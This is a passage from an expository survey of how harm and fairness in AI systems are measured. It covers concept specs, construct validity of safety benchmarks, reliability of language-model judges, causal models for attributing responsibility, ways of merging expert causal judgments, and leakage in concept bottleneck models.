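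Keeping systematization separate from operationalization lets more people take part, because someone who can't read the scoring code can still object that the definition leaves out a pattern. Wallach and colleagues think machine-learning researchers often skip systematization. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two popular tests for stereotypes in language models, start from a loose definition and leave crowdworkers to rely on their own ideas of what a stereotype is. The crowdworkers may disagree, for example, about whether a factually true generalization can be a stereotype.

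### Writing the definition down

A definition in prose leaves a lot to the annotator. Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, propose a fixed format, the *concept spec*. It consists of *patterns*, each of which describes one way the concept can show up in text. A pattern is a template with blanks, or *slots*, and the spec lists and defines the *slot values* that can fill each blank. It also defines the key terms and names the theories that justify including the pattern. Part of a spec for hate-based rhetoric looks like this:

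| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Pattern | Text refers to a *target group* and conveys a *hate expression* toward it |
| Key term | A target group is a set of people who share at least one protected characteristic |
| Values for *target group* | Race or ethnicity; religion; gender, sexual orientation or gender identity; disability, age, caste or class |
| Values for *hate expression* | Slur; negative stereotype; dehumanisation or demonisation |
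| Theories | The United Nations' 2019 strategy on hate speech, a European anti-racism recommendation and an academic study |

This pattern covers twelve kinds of text because one slot has four possible values and the other has three. The sentence about older workers shows that its classification depends heavily on how those values are defined. Comparing older workers to a disease is dehumanisation, with age as the target group. "Dead wood" is harder to classify because dehumanisation here covers comparisons with animals, diseases and existential threats, but not objects. An annotator might record a negative stereotype or nothing.

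Writing a spec by hand takes a great deal of reading and discussion. Agarwal and colleagues tested whether a language model, OpenAI's o3, could supply a first draft. Their *direct systematizer* is a single prompt that explains the task, the format and the criteria for a good spec. Their *multi-agent systematizer* imitates the way people would go about it:

1. A research agent reviews the literature and writes a report.
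2. Other agents play a panel of experts. Each proposes things to look for, and a moderator merges the proposals and sends them back for further rounds.
3. One agent drafts the spec and another scores it against the criteria, and they repeat this until they have a final version.

The researchers tried both on two concepts, hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy, which concerns how empathetic an AI system seems to its users. For comparison, they translated a published account of each concept into the same format. A different expert judged each concept, spending about 15 hours and giving scores from 1 to 5. Both experts co-authored the paper, but neither helped produce the specs.

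| | Hate: multi-agent | Hate: direct | Hate: published | Empathy: multi-agent | Empathy: direct | Empathy: published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Connection to observable things | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Fineness of distinctions | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Traceable decisions and sources | 3 | – | 4 | 2 | – | 5 |
| Completeness | 4 | – | 4 | 4 | – | 4 |
| Relevance to stakeholders | 4 | – | 2 | 4 | – | 4 |

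The dashes appear because the direct systematizer leaves no record of how it reached its spec. The multi-agent version does, and that is its main benefit, since its specs were no better overall. The published accounts scored poorly partly because they were not written for this format. With one expert per concept, a one-point difference could be a matter of taste, but taste can't easily explain the score of 1 for clarity given to all three specs of hate-based rhetoric, none of which was ready to use.

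### Same word, different divisions

Agarwal and colleagues also measured how far the specs agree with one another. They labelled the same texts twice, once under each of two specs, and trained a simple statistical model to predict the labels of one spec from those of the other. For each label, the *information recoverability* is

recoverability = 1 − (prediction error) / (uncertainty without any prediction)

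Both quantities, cross-entropy and entropy, come from information theory, and the overall figure is a weighted average across the labels. It is 1 if the first spec's labels completely determine the second's, and 0 if they don't help predict them.

For hate-based rhetoric, the figures ranged from 0.345 to 0.505. The multi-agent spec predicted the direct one better (0.505) than the reverse (0.391), which suggests that the direct spec makes coarser distinctions. For digital empathy, the two AI-written specs predicted each other at 0.277 and 0.317, and every comparison with the published account fell between 0.124 and 0.172. That account rates empathy on scales, while the AI-written specs sort it into types. Careless labelling would also lower these figures, so they don't measure conceptual disagreement alone. Still, two companies could both report an "empathy" score after measuring largely different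 things.

The main failure of the AI-written specs was inconsistency between a slot's definition and its values. In the multi-agent spec for hate-based rhetoric, the definition of *target group* listed protected characteristics, including nationality and religion. The slot's values omitted some of the listed characteristics and included migration status, which wasn't in the definition. An annotator who follows the values will therefore miss some of what the definition covers, and the final count won't support a claim about "target groups" as defined. Another slot, for supposed inborn inferiority, had values for low intelligence, moral corruption, criminal nature and disease, so no value fit a passage calling a group physically inferior.

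Other definitions were too mechanical. One counted a chatbot's message as emotional support if it contained "here for you", "listen" or "understand", so "You don't understand anything" would have passed. Agarwal and colleagues found the mismatch between slots and values only in the AI-written specs. They haven't yet tested whether better specs lead to better annotations.

### Seven ways for a score to fail

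*Construct validity* is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is meant to capture. It differs from *reliability*, which is the degree to which a measurement comes out the same when somebody repeats it. A bathroom scale that always shows five kilos too many is reliable but not valid. Wallach and colleagues describe seven kinds of evidence about validity, and a score for harm or fairness can fail on any of them:

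| Kind of validity | What to check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the measure look reasonable? | A hospital's harm score counts only deaths, so a patient who loses a leg counts as unharmed. |
| Content | Does it cover the important aspects of the concept and nothing else? | A score for demeaning text omits calling people with disabilities "inspirational", to which some of them object. |
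| Convergent | Does it agree with other validated measures of the same or a similar concept? | A classifier trained to find the same patterns gives very different counts. |
| Discriminant | Does it differ from measures of other concepts? | The score rises with any hostile text, whether or not it concerns a social group. |
| Hypothesis | Does it confirm what people already know about the concept? | Users often complain about demeaning text, but the outputs they complain about have ordinary scores. |
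| Predictive | Does it predict related things outside the measure? | Demeaning text is more common when a user's prompt mentions a group, but the score is no help in guessing which prompts did. |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | A company blocks high-scoring text, including help for a disabled user who is writing about abuse she suffered. |

Whether a measure is valid depends on the context in which it is used. One that works for a chatbot in one country may fail in another where people use different insults. Wallach and colleagues say that nobody has a definitive answer to how much validity is enough, but they want stronger evidence when more is at stake.

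### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models from leading conferences. Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested, including that of "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark measured the intended concept (construct validity), and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. These percentages are approximate, because when two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement beyond chance averaged only 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

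Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested convergent and discriminant validity. They ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank the models in a similar order. Safety benchmarks with the same label often produced only weakly correlated rankings. The problem with benchmarks of abilities such as reasoning and knowledge was that their rankings often correlated as strongly across labels as within them.

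A weak correlation between two benchmarks may mean that one of them is bad, or that both are good measures of different things that share a name. Nobody can tell which is true without a systematized concept for each benchmark. Desai and colleagues also assigned the labels themselves, sometimes grouping benchmarks whose stated aims differed.

The clearest case is BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups that companies use to test models for bias. Models' rankings by accuracy on BBQ resembled their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than their rankings on other bias benchmarks. This makes sense because a model that reads carefully will answer more of the questions correctly, whatever stereotypes it has picked up. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias score when they release a model, so a reported improvement in bias may mean only that the new model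 reasons better.

### Language models as judges

Annotating thousands of outputs by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly have a language model do the scoring. The usual evidence for such a *judge* is convergent, meaning that its scores agree with people's. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) object in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that such agreement supports the judge only if the human scores are valid and concern the same concept. They looked at three papers that tested judges on SummEval, a collection of news summaries that people had rated for qualities such as fluency. One paper used the original definition of fluency, another used a new one, and the third gave none. The papers also used different scales.

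Raw agreement can flatter a judge too, since two raters who guess will sometimes give the same answer. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, calculated kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, for 21 judges. On MT-Bench, where human experts had compared pairs of chatbot answers, the best judge agreed with the experts 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because 84.9% agreement on two equally common answers would give a kappa of about 0.70, and the 84.9% leaves out pairs that the experts called ties. On JudgeBench, whose items have objectively correct answers, the best kappa was 0.875. Judging whether a text is harmful is often more like the MT-Bench task, because there may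 be no correct answer. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, found no chance-corrected figure in 26 of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, though he picked the papers to illustrate particular problems.

Norman and colleagues also found judges that were both consistent and biased. Qwen 3 8B almost always repeated its verdicts, with a reliability above 0.95. But it favoured the answer in one position about 69% of the time, even though the researchers showed every pair in both orders. Most of the newer and larger models had much less position bias.

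A valid judge should be unaffected by changes that don't matter and respond to those that do. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both, using the question of whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Sentences were given small edits, and three people decided which edits made the claim stronger or broader. Seven judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the edits that changed only the wording or format, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that altered the claim. The rate was 44.5% for edits that strengthened a quantifier and 21.0% for those that removed a hedge such as "may". A judge that always gave the same verdict would score perfectly on the wording and format edits, so consistency alone is weak evidence of validity. The seven judges were mostly small, cheap models, and stronger ones may do better.

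Chen and colleagues also tested the human-labelled and other public data that researchers use to validate judges. On four of these datasets, a program that saw only surface features such as length and punctuation picked the preferred answer between 55% and 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of a judge's agreement with the labels could therefore come from preferring answers of a certain length.

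Similar weaknesses appear when judges score harm. Chehbouni and colleagues cite experiments in which adding an apology to unsafe text could lead a safety judge to classify it as harmless. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compares two judges that scored the same models. The judges agreed almost perfectly on how often the models refused harmless requests (a correlation of 0.990), but much less on harmful compliance in borderline cases (0.356). They disagreed mostly about answers that gave indirect help or came with a disclaimer, so a company could lower its reported rate of harm just by switching judges.

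The most detailed evidence concerns hate speech. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models rate comments using ten questions that earlier researchers had developed with human raters. They analysed the answers with a *Rasch model*, which separates the comment from the question and the rater:

log(*p*ₖ / *p*ₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Here *p*ₖ is the probability of giving answer *k*, with higher answers meaning more hateful. The comment's hatefulness is θ, the question's difficulty is δ, and the rater's severity is α, which is how hateful a comment must be before the rater gives a higher answer. τₖ is the threshold for moving from one answer to the next. If one rater's α is one unit higher than another's, a comment must be one unit more hateful to have the same odds of a higher answer from that rater. A plain average of the ratings would mix up the comment's hatefulness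 with the raters' severity.

The models ranked the comments in nearly the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.916. But on the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide, the thresholds were out of order, so the step to "strongly agree" could require less hatefulness than the step to "agree". The models still agreed well with one another on the violence question (0.758 after correcting for chance), so checking agreement alone would not have revealed the problem. People had trouble with these scales too, and the analysis of their ratings reduces all three questions to two possible answers. A company could therefore use the models' ratings fairly safely to rank comments, but not to delete everything rated "strongly agree" for violence.

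*LLJ Cards* (2026) recommends that anyone who uses a judge document the systematized concept, the criteria used to measure it and what those criteria might miss. This documentation gives critics a definition to test the judge against, though it doesn't make the judge valid.

### Counting outcomes and tracing causes

A measure defines what a program looks for, but it usually doesn't show what caused what. Under the invented hospital's program, 280 of every 1,000 patients fail to recover, so a harm score that counts failed recoveries is 280. But only 60 of those patients would have recovered on the standard dose. The count would also rise if the hospital admitted more patients with stubborn infections, even if the program worked as before. Similarly, a score of 2 for the sentence about older workers doesn't show that the sentence made any older worker worse off.

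Wallach and colleagues require a systematized concept to explain either how the concept causes the observable things or how those things define it. Kidney damage causes a high blood value, for example, whereas comparing people to a disease is part of the definition of demeaning text. The causal link justifies using the blood value as an indicator of kidney damage, but it doesn't show whether the dose, an older illness or something else caused the damage.

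Causal definitions in turn depend on measurement. Suppose the hospital sets its threshold for kidney damage so high that it misses Mrs Adler's. Her chart then shows that she got the high dose, had no kidney damage and did not recover. No such patient can exist under the hospital's equations, so the program cannot work out what would have happened to her on the standard dose.

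## What must experts supply, and what happens when they disagree?

Blood tests alone don't show where to set the threshold that missed Mrs Adler's kidney damage. A kidney specialist has to choose it. Before a causal decomposition can produce a verdict, people have to supply four things:

| What people supply | In medicine | In law |
|---|---|---|
| Variables and their ranges | Clinicians choose which doses, symptoms and side effects to record | Statutes and the parties' claims determine which acts and losses matter |
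| Equations | Doctors and pharmacologists explain how the drug works, with help from trials | Expert witnesses explain the mechanism, and jurors add common sense |
| Defaults and utilities | Guidelines suggest a default treatment, and patients can say how bad each outcome would be | Statutes and earlier cases say what people owe one another, and courts put a price on losses |
| Criteria for a correct verdict | Panels of doctors write them | Judges set them, and higher courts can overrule the result |

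Data help most with the equations, although several sets of equations can fit the same records and trials. Data help less with the other rows, because no trial can show whether kidney damage is worse than a lasting infection, or what a patient was entitled to expect.

### From a court case to basic categories

In *On automatic causal reasoning for legal analysis*, Lehmann and Breuker (2000) set out to automate part of the reasoning lawyers use to attribute responsibility. Their test case was an American lawsuit from 1928. A seller sold a 13-year-old boy an air rifle, although the law forbade selling one to anyone under 16. The boy's mother told him to return it, but the seller refused to take it back, so she hid it. Six months later the boy found the rifle and let a playmate use it. The playmate accidentally shot someone, who lost the sight of one eye.

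Lehmann and Breuker turned for the expert analysis to *Causation in the Law*, in which H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré studied how lawyers talk about causes. Hart and Honoré distinguish three ways of causing an event: starting a physical process that leads to it, giving someone else a reason to bring it about, and giving someone else an opportunity to bring it about. In the air rifle case, the playmate started a physical process, the boy gave the playmate the opportunity, and the seller gave the boy his opportunity.

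The project led to an *ontology*, an explicit list of the kinds of things a program can reason about. It breaks legal responsibility down in three steps:

1. Legal responsibility is defined in terms of liability (roughly, being open to a claim or penalty) and accountability (having to answer for what happened).
2. Attributing responsibility requires *causation in fact*, which the ontology defines using Hart and Honoré's physical processes, reasons and opportunities.
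3. Those notions rest on basic categories such as object, agent, process, event and act.

"The seller caused the injury" then means that one agent gave another an opportunity by selling, and that a chain of further acts ended in a physical process (the pellet's flight) and an event (the injury). In *An ontology of physical causation* (2007), Lehmann and Gangemi wrote some of the physical part in a language that programs can process. Opportunities are harder to formalize because somebody still has to judge whether a sale gives a boy an opportunity six months later, after his mother has hidden the rifle.

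Lehmann and Breuker also wrote structural equations for the case. Under the but-for test, both the seller and the mother were causes, since nobody would have been shot if the seller had not sold the rifle or if the mother had got rid of it. To find a single chain of causes, they simplified the equation for whether the boy found the rifle so that it depended only on the sale. They argued that the boy could not have found the rifle without the sale, whereas a different choice by his mother would not always have stopped him. But their first equations had treated the sale and the mother's choice alike, so the verdict against the seller came from the modellers' judgment. They ask whether intuition is enough to decide which of two such models is correct.

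Hart and Honoré's analysis has some independent support. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers draws on experimental psychology to argue that their two main principles, which concern abnormal events and human choices, are empirically well founded.

Liability also requires more than causation in fact. Pisano, Prakken and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling Cause-in-Fact in Legal Cases through Defeasible Argumentation*, list four further conditions. The harm must have come about in a legally relevant way, and the agent must have the right relation to the event, for example by being responsible for the person who caused it. The agent must also have had any mental state the law requires, and there must be no ground for excluding liability, such as self-defence.

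Their own model covers only causation in fact, which it represents as arguments that opponents can attack. Under one rule, if Suzy decides to throw a stone, she throws it. Showing that Billy grabbed her arm defeats that rule and every conclusion that depends on it. This approach suits a courtroom because opposing experts don't have to agree on a single model first.

### Merging two experts' models

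A hospital manager who has to choose a remedy does need to combine what the experts say. Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern (2020), in *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments*, give a method for this. Two models are *fully compatible* if they allow the same values for each variable they share and if, for each shared variable that either model explains, one model is at least as informative as the other. When both models have the same background variables, that requires three things:

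- The variable's direct causes in the simpler model are also its nearest shared causes in the more detailed one, which may add steps in between.
- In the more detailed model, the background variables affect it only through those direct causes.
- Both models give it the same value whenever we set the other shared variables to the same values.

If the two models are compatible, the merged model contains all the variables of both and takes the equation for each variable from the model that describes it in more detail. Alrajeh and colleagues prove that the merged model preserves the conclusions of both.

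Suppose a software engineer and a kidney specialist each model the invented hospital. They agree on how frailty (*F*), a stubborn infection (*I*) and a misread chart (*K*) affect the dose (*D*) and recovery (*R*), but each adds one variable:

- The engineer adds *L*, which is 1 if the program reads the chart as a frail patient's. In her model, *L* = 1 if *F* and *K* differ, *D* = 1 − *L*, and *R* = (1 − *D* × *F*) × max(*D*, 1 − *I*).
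- The specialist adds kidney damage, *S*. In his model, *D* = 1 if *F* = *K*, *S* = *D* × *F*, and *R* = (1 − *S*) × max(*D*, 1 − *I*).

The models are compatible. The merged model takes the equation for *D* from the engineer and the equation for *R* from the specialist, so the hospital can study what would happen if it both corrected the program's reading and protected the patient's kidneys.

Suppose the manager doesn't fully trust either expert, and gives the engineer a 0.6 chance of being right and the specialist 0.7. The method treats these chances as independent, removes any combination that cannot be true, and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1.

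| Who is right | Chance before rescaling | If the models are compatible | If they are incompatible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the engineer | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Only the specialist | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Both | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 0.48 | – |

(Alrajeh and colleagues use the same two confidences in an example about domestic violence, but the results they print, 0.23, 0.36 and 0.41, don't follow from their formula.)

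The manager can compare remedies for a patient like Mrs Adler, who is frail and has a mild infection, and whose chart the program misread. Correcting the program's reading would cure her in the engineer's model and in the merged one, which together have a probability of 0.68. Protecting her kidneys would cure her in the specialist's model and in the merged one, which together have a probability of 0.80. If the two remedies cost the same, the manager should protect her kidneys.

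Now suppose the engineer denies that frailty matters, so that her equation for recovery is *R* = max(*D*, 1 − *I*). The two models are then incompatible. For a frail patient with a stubborn infection, the engineer would expect the high dose to work and the specialist would expect it to fail. The manager should give it a 0.39 chance of working.

The rescaling leaves out the possibility that every expert is wrong. If two experts submit identical models and the manager gives each only a 0.1 chance of being right, the method assigns that model a probability of 1. The experts' independence is also doubtful, since those who learned from the same textbooks may share the same mistakes.

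### Disagreement or a different focus?

Some experts disagree only because they studied different things. The engineer may have left out frailty because she tested the program only on robust patients. In *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2020) therefore also record which variables each expert considered as possible causes. They prefer one expert's equation if that expert considered everything the other did and can explain the other's observations. The specialist can explain the engineer's observations because his equation gives the same results as hers for robust patients. If she had studied frail patients and found no effect, he could not explain her findings, and the disagreement would be real.

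Some disagreements will remain. In 2014, Bradley, Dietrich and List proved that no method of merging causal models can always satisfy a short list of reasonable-looking requirements. Alrajeh and colleagues avoid this result by merging only compatible models and by rejecting one of the requirements, a form of neutrality, as unreasonable.

They also suggest dividing a large model into parts, so that a dispute about one part doesn't block the rest. Their example is the inquiry into the death of Baby P, a British child who died in 2007 after months of abuse. Each expert knew one area, such as social services, the police or the courts. The researchers had to split social services into two parts, because a family visit could lead to a court hearing, and the hearing then affected whether the child went on the child protection register. An investigator could reuse some of the parts to model the earlier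 death of Victoria Climbié, in which social workers had also missed signs of abuse.

Another option is to leave contested causes out of the shared model. *The Ontological Neutrality Theorem* (2026) argues that records can serve people who disagree only if they contain no causal or normative commitments. The hospital would record the dose and the blood values as facts, and "the dose damaged her kidneys" as the specialist's claim. This preserves the disagreement, but a manager choosing a remedy still needs something like the weights above.

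### Can a language model replace the experts?

Experts' time is expensive, so researchers have asked language models to draw the causal graph instead. They usually score the graph with F1, which combines the share of proposed links that are correct (*precision*) with the share of correct links that the model finds (*recall*). A perfect score is 1.

A high score can come from remembering a published graph. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, tested models from the GPT-4 period. On Asia, a well-known small network about lung disease, a language model that explored the graph step by step had an F1 of 0.93. The researchers then tried four graphs that experts had published more recently:

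| Graph | Best method using data only | Best method using a language model only | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, lungs (11 variables) | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Alzheimer's disease (11) | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Bus delays in Sweden (11) | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| COVID-19, complications (63) | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

When the researchers gave a model only the name and variables of Asia, it supplied every link. Some of those links may have come from common knowledge, such as that smoking leads to lung cancer. Stronger evidence of recall comes from *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026), in which GPT-5 nano reproduced Asia almost perfectly from its name alone, though it showed little or no memory of four other networks. *DMCD* (2026), which presents another method based on a language model, found no sign of recall in its tests, so the problem depends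 on the model and the graph.

The experts' graphs are also imperfect standards for scoring a model. The five specialists who contributed to the Alzheimer's graph drew substantially different graphs, and the combined version includes every link that at least two of them drew. A language model can therefore lose points for omitting a link that three of the five also omitted. Where the researchers had no real data, they simulated some from the experts' graph, so the data-based methods could not have revealed a mistake by the experts.

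Newer models still propose too many links. *Causal Modeling of Adverse Pregnancy Outcomes via Adaptive LLM Proposals* (2026) compared graphs from GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.3 with reference graphs, one of which came from obstetrics experts. The language models found more true links than methods that used only data, but they also proposed more false ones. Using data to prune the graph can remove true links too. In the pregnancy study, one standard pruning method removed so many that errors in the causal conclusions rose by 138%.

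*LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026) gives the variables neutral names to try to prevent recall. It then asks three models two versions of the question, three times each, and merges the 18 answers. This resembles consulting a panel of experts, but answers from the same model are likely to share its mistakes, so a formula for combining them should not assume independence.

A more cautious approach is to have a language model write the draft and experts check it. *Expert-Guided g-computation with Large Language Models for Estimating Causal Effects on Timings* (2026) does this for hospital quality improvement. GPT-5 mini draws a causal graph for each patient in five steps and must quote the patient's chart so reviewers can check its reasoning. According to the paper, earlier research found that a single prompt was accurate only for graphs of up to five variables. Even a perfect graph would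 not give the hospital equations for how the variables affect one another.

### Who decides what a good answer is?

HealthBench, a test from OpenAI, is probably the largest effort to have experts write criteria for medical answers. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar Chinese test, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. Each criterion describes something that an answer should contain or avoid, and is worth between −10 and 10 points. These points act as utilities, because they determine how many small merits can make up for one dangerous mistake. *GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench because its physicians gave no clear reasons for the point values and did not link the criteria to graded medical evidence.

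In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether answers met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. Because they judged a criterion met 77% of the time, they would often agree by chance, so their kappa (agreement corrected for chance) is only about 0.37.

Choosing stricter or more lenient physicians would hardly reduce disagreement. Differences in strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in judgments, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation was ambiguous or lacked important context, but no higher when the medical question had no settled answer. Fuller case descriptions might therefore help, although missing context explained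 only about 3% of the variation.

This disagreement also limits what an automatic grader can achieve. In a sample of 3,000 judgments, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with one another (0.707 against 0.681, on a version of F1). Rewriting the criteria may not raise a grader's agreement with people. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying criteria without human labels made language-model judges agree more with one another, but no more with people.

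Measuring agreement among physicians also leaves out patients. A panel of doctors might all agree that curing an infection is worth some kidney damage, while patients on dialysis might disagree. Similarly, a panel without disabled members might never list "inspirational" as a demeaning word. To find such gaps, a hospital would have to ask patients to write their own criteria, then measure agreement between patients and physicians as well as within each group.

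## Can a machine learn the parts of a concept from data?

A hospital could train a neural network on labelled examples instead of asking experts to write down every part of a concept and a rule for combining them. An ordinary network trained this way gives an answer without reasons for it. A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts concepts that people have named, then uses those concepts to predict the answer. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020, and most later methods modify it.

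Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters: Synthetic Benchmarks for Concept Bottleneck Models*, illustrate it with melanoma, a skin cancer:

1. The input is a close-up photograph of a patient's skin.
2. The first part of the network gives each concept a score from 0 to 1, such as 0.9 for "dots" and 0.2 for "streaks".
3. The second part receives only these scores and turns them into a probability of melanoma.
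4. A doctor looks at the photograph, finds no dots, and changes the 0.9 to 0. The second part then recomputes the probability.

To train the network, developers need examples labelled with both the concepts and the right answer. They can train the two parts separately, in sequence, or together. Training them together means minimizing a weighted sum of the concept and answer errors. Labelling is the main expense, since a task with 50 concepts needs 50 concept labels for every photograph.

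Researchers call step 4 a concept intervention, but "correction" is a better word here because the step changes a number inside the model and nothing about the patient. A radiologist can also use it to give the model a hint, for example by entering "bone spurs" before the model processes an X-ray. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) lists three usual tests of such a model: how accurate its answers are, how accurate its concepts are, and whether its answers improve as people correct more concepts.

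Concept bottleneck models don't require images. Skirzyński and colleagues point out that a language model that answers fixed questions about a case, together with a rule that maps the answers to a decision, is also a concept bottleneck model. For example, a language model could answer whether an agent acted freely and whether the agent foresaw the outcome, and a rule could then compute blame from the answers.

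### When a score carries more than its name

A concept score can carry information unrelated to the concept, a problem researchers call *leakage*. Suppose the invented hospital trains a model to predict recovery on the standard dose, and "frail" is one of its concepts. The true label is yes or no, but the score can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The model could give frail patients with mild infections 0.91 and frail patients with stubborn infections 0.97, and the second part of the network could learn to use the difference. A doctor would interpret both scores as "frail". If she changed the score to 1, she would erase the information about the infection and might make the prediction worse.

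Espinosa Zarlenga defines two forms of leakage using *mutual information*, *I*(*A*; *B*), which measures how much knowing *A* reduces uncertainty about *B*. Let *Ĉ*ᵢ be the model's version of concept *i*, *C*ᵢ the true label, and *Y* the right answer:

- Task leakage: *I*(*Ĉ*ᵢ; *Y*) > *I*(*C*ᵢ; *Y*), so the score reveals more about the answer than the concept itself does.
- Leakage between concepts: *I*(*Ĉ*ᵢ; *C*ⱼ) > *I*(*C*ᵢ; *C*ⱼ), so the score reveals more about some other concept *j* than it should.

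A leaking model can be very accurate, even in predicting its concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts whether a person is male and encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". In benchmarking terms, such a score lacks construct validity.

A bottleneck can classify images accurately even when its concepts are meaningless. In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) replaced the concepts with random phrases from a dictionary. Their models scored each concept by how close its text was to the image in CLIP, a network that represents images and texts as lists of numbers in the same space. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, a model with 60 meaningless phrases classified 89.2% of the images correctly, compared with about 91% for models with sensible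 concepts. With enough phrases, the scores together preserve most of what CLIP recorded about the image, whatever the phrases mean. Even with sensible concepts, an ordinary bottleneck could classify a cat partly by its scores for "vehicle body paint" and "side doors".

Since accuracy doesn't reveal leakage, researchers have devised separate tests for it. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes a score for each of the two forms of leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a simpler check, shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining the model. The shuffled labels carry no information about the image or the answer, so a model that still answers well must be getting its information some other way. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage, but an earlier design that uses no human concept labels leaked strongly.

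Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is useful. A list of concepts is rarely complete, and a model that has to recognize reptiles will do badly if it can use only the listed concepts and "scales" is not among them. Leakage can be "benign" if developers train the model to answer well after people correct all its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that no model, leaky or not, can fully explain its answers if its list of concepts is incomplete.

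That is a good argument for allowing leakage in a bird classifier, but a weaker one for allowing it in a system that judges harm or blame, because the accused must be able to contest the grounds for the verdict. A strict bottleneck that lacks a concept makes more mistakes, but each mistake follows from the concepts it lists, so the accused can point to the concept that is wrong or missing.

### Finding sub-concepts inside a labelled concept

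Some of the extra information in a concept consists of finer distinctions that nobody labelled. Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, use this to build a hierarchy. They start with a *concept embedding model*, which represents each concept by two lists of numbers (vectors), one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to the concept's probability. The vector for "contains vegetables" has room to record which vegetables. Their method, Concept Splitting, recovers such details:

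1. Train the model with broad labels only, such as "contains vegetables".
2. Collect the concept's vectors for all the training images, and separate the images in which the model found vegetables from those in which it didn't.
3. Train a *sparse autoencoder* on each group. This is a network that learns a large dictionary of features and has to rebuild every vector from just a few of them.
4. Treat each feature as a candidate sub-concept, and label every image by whether it activates the feature. A person can look at the images that activate it most strongly and give it a name, such as "contains onions".

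Features from the first group are *positive* sub-concepts, which can be present only if the parent is. Features from the second are *negative* sub-concepts, which can be present only if the parent is absent. The researchers then train a new model, HiCEM, with both levels. It estimates the parent's probability as

*p* = ½ (*p*⁺ + 1 − *p*⁻)

where *p*⁺ is the probability of the likeliest positive sub-concept and *p*⁻ that of the likeliest negative one. If "onions" has 0.9, "carrots" 0.2 and the likeliest negative sub-concept 0.3, then "contains vegetables" gets ½ (0.9 + 0.7) = 0.8. The sub-concepts also determine the parent's vectors. The "present" vector is the sum of the positive sub-concepts' vectors, each weighted by its probability, and the negative ones supply the "absent" vector in the same way.

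The sub-concept score in the table is the chance that the model ranks a random image with the sub-concept above a random one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Images | Sub-concept score | HiCEM's accuracy | Accuracy without the hierarchy | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.93 | 92% | 92% | 94% |
| Simple shapes | 0.93 | 87% | 89% | 89% |
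| Birds (CUB) | 0.85 | 74% | 76% | 80% |
| Animals (AwA2) | 0.88 | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Computer-drawn kitchens | 0.88 | 65% | 66% | 67% |
| ImageNet (everyday objects and animals) | – | 78% | 79% | 77% |

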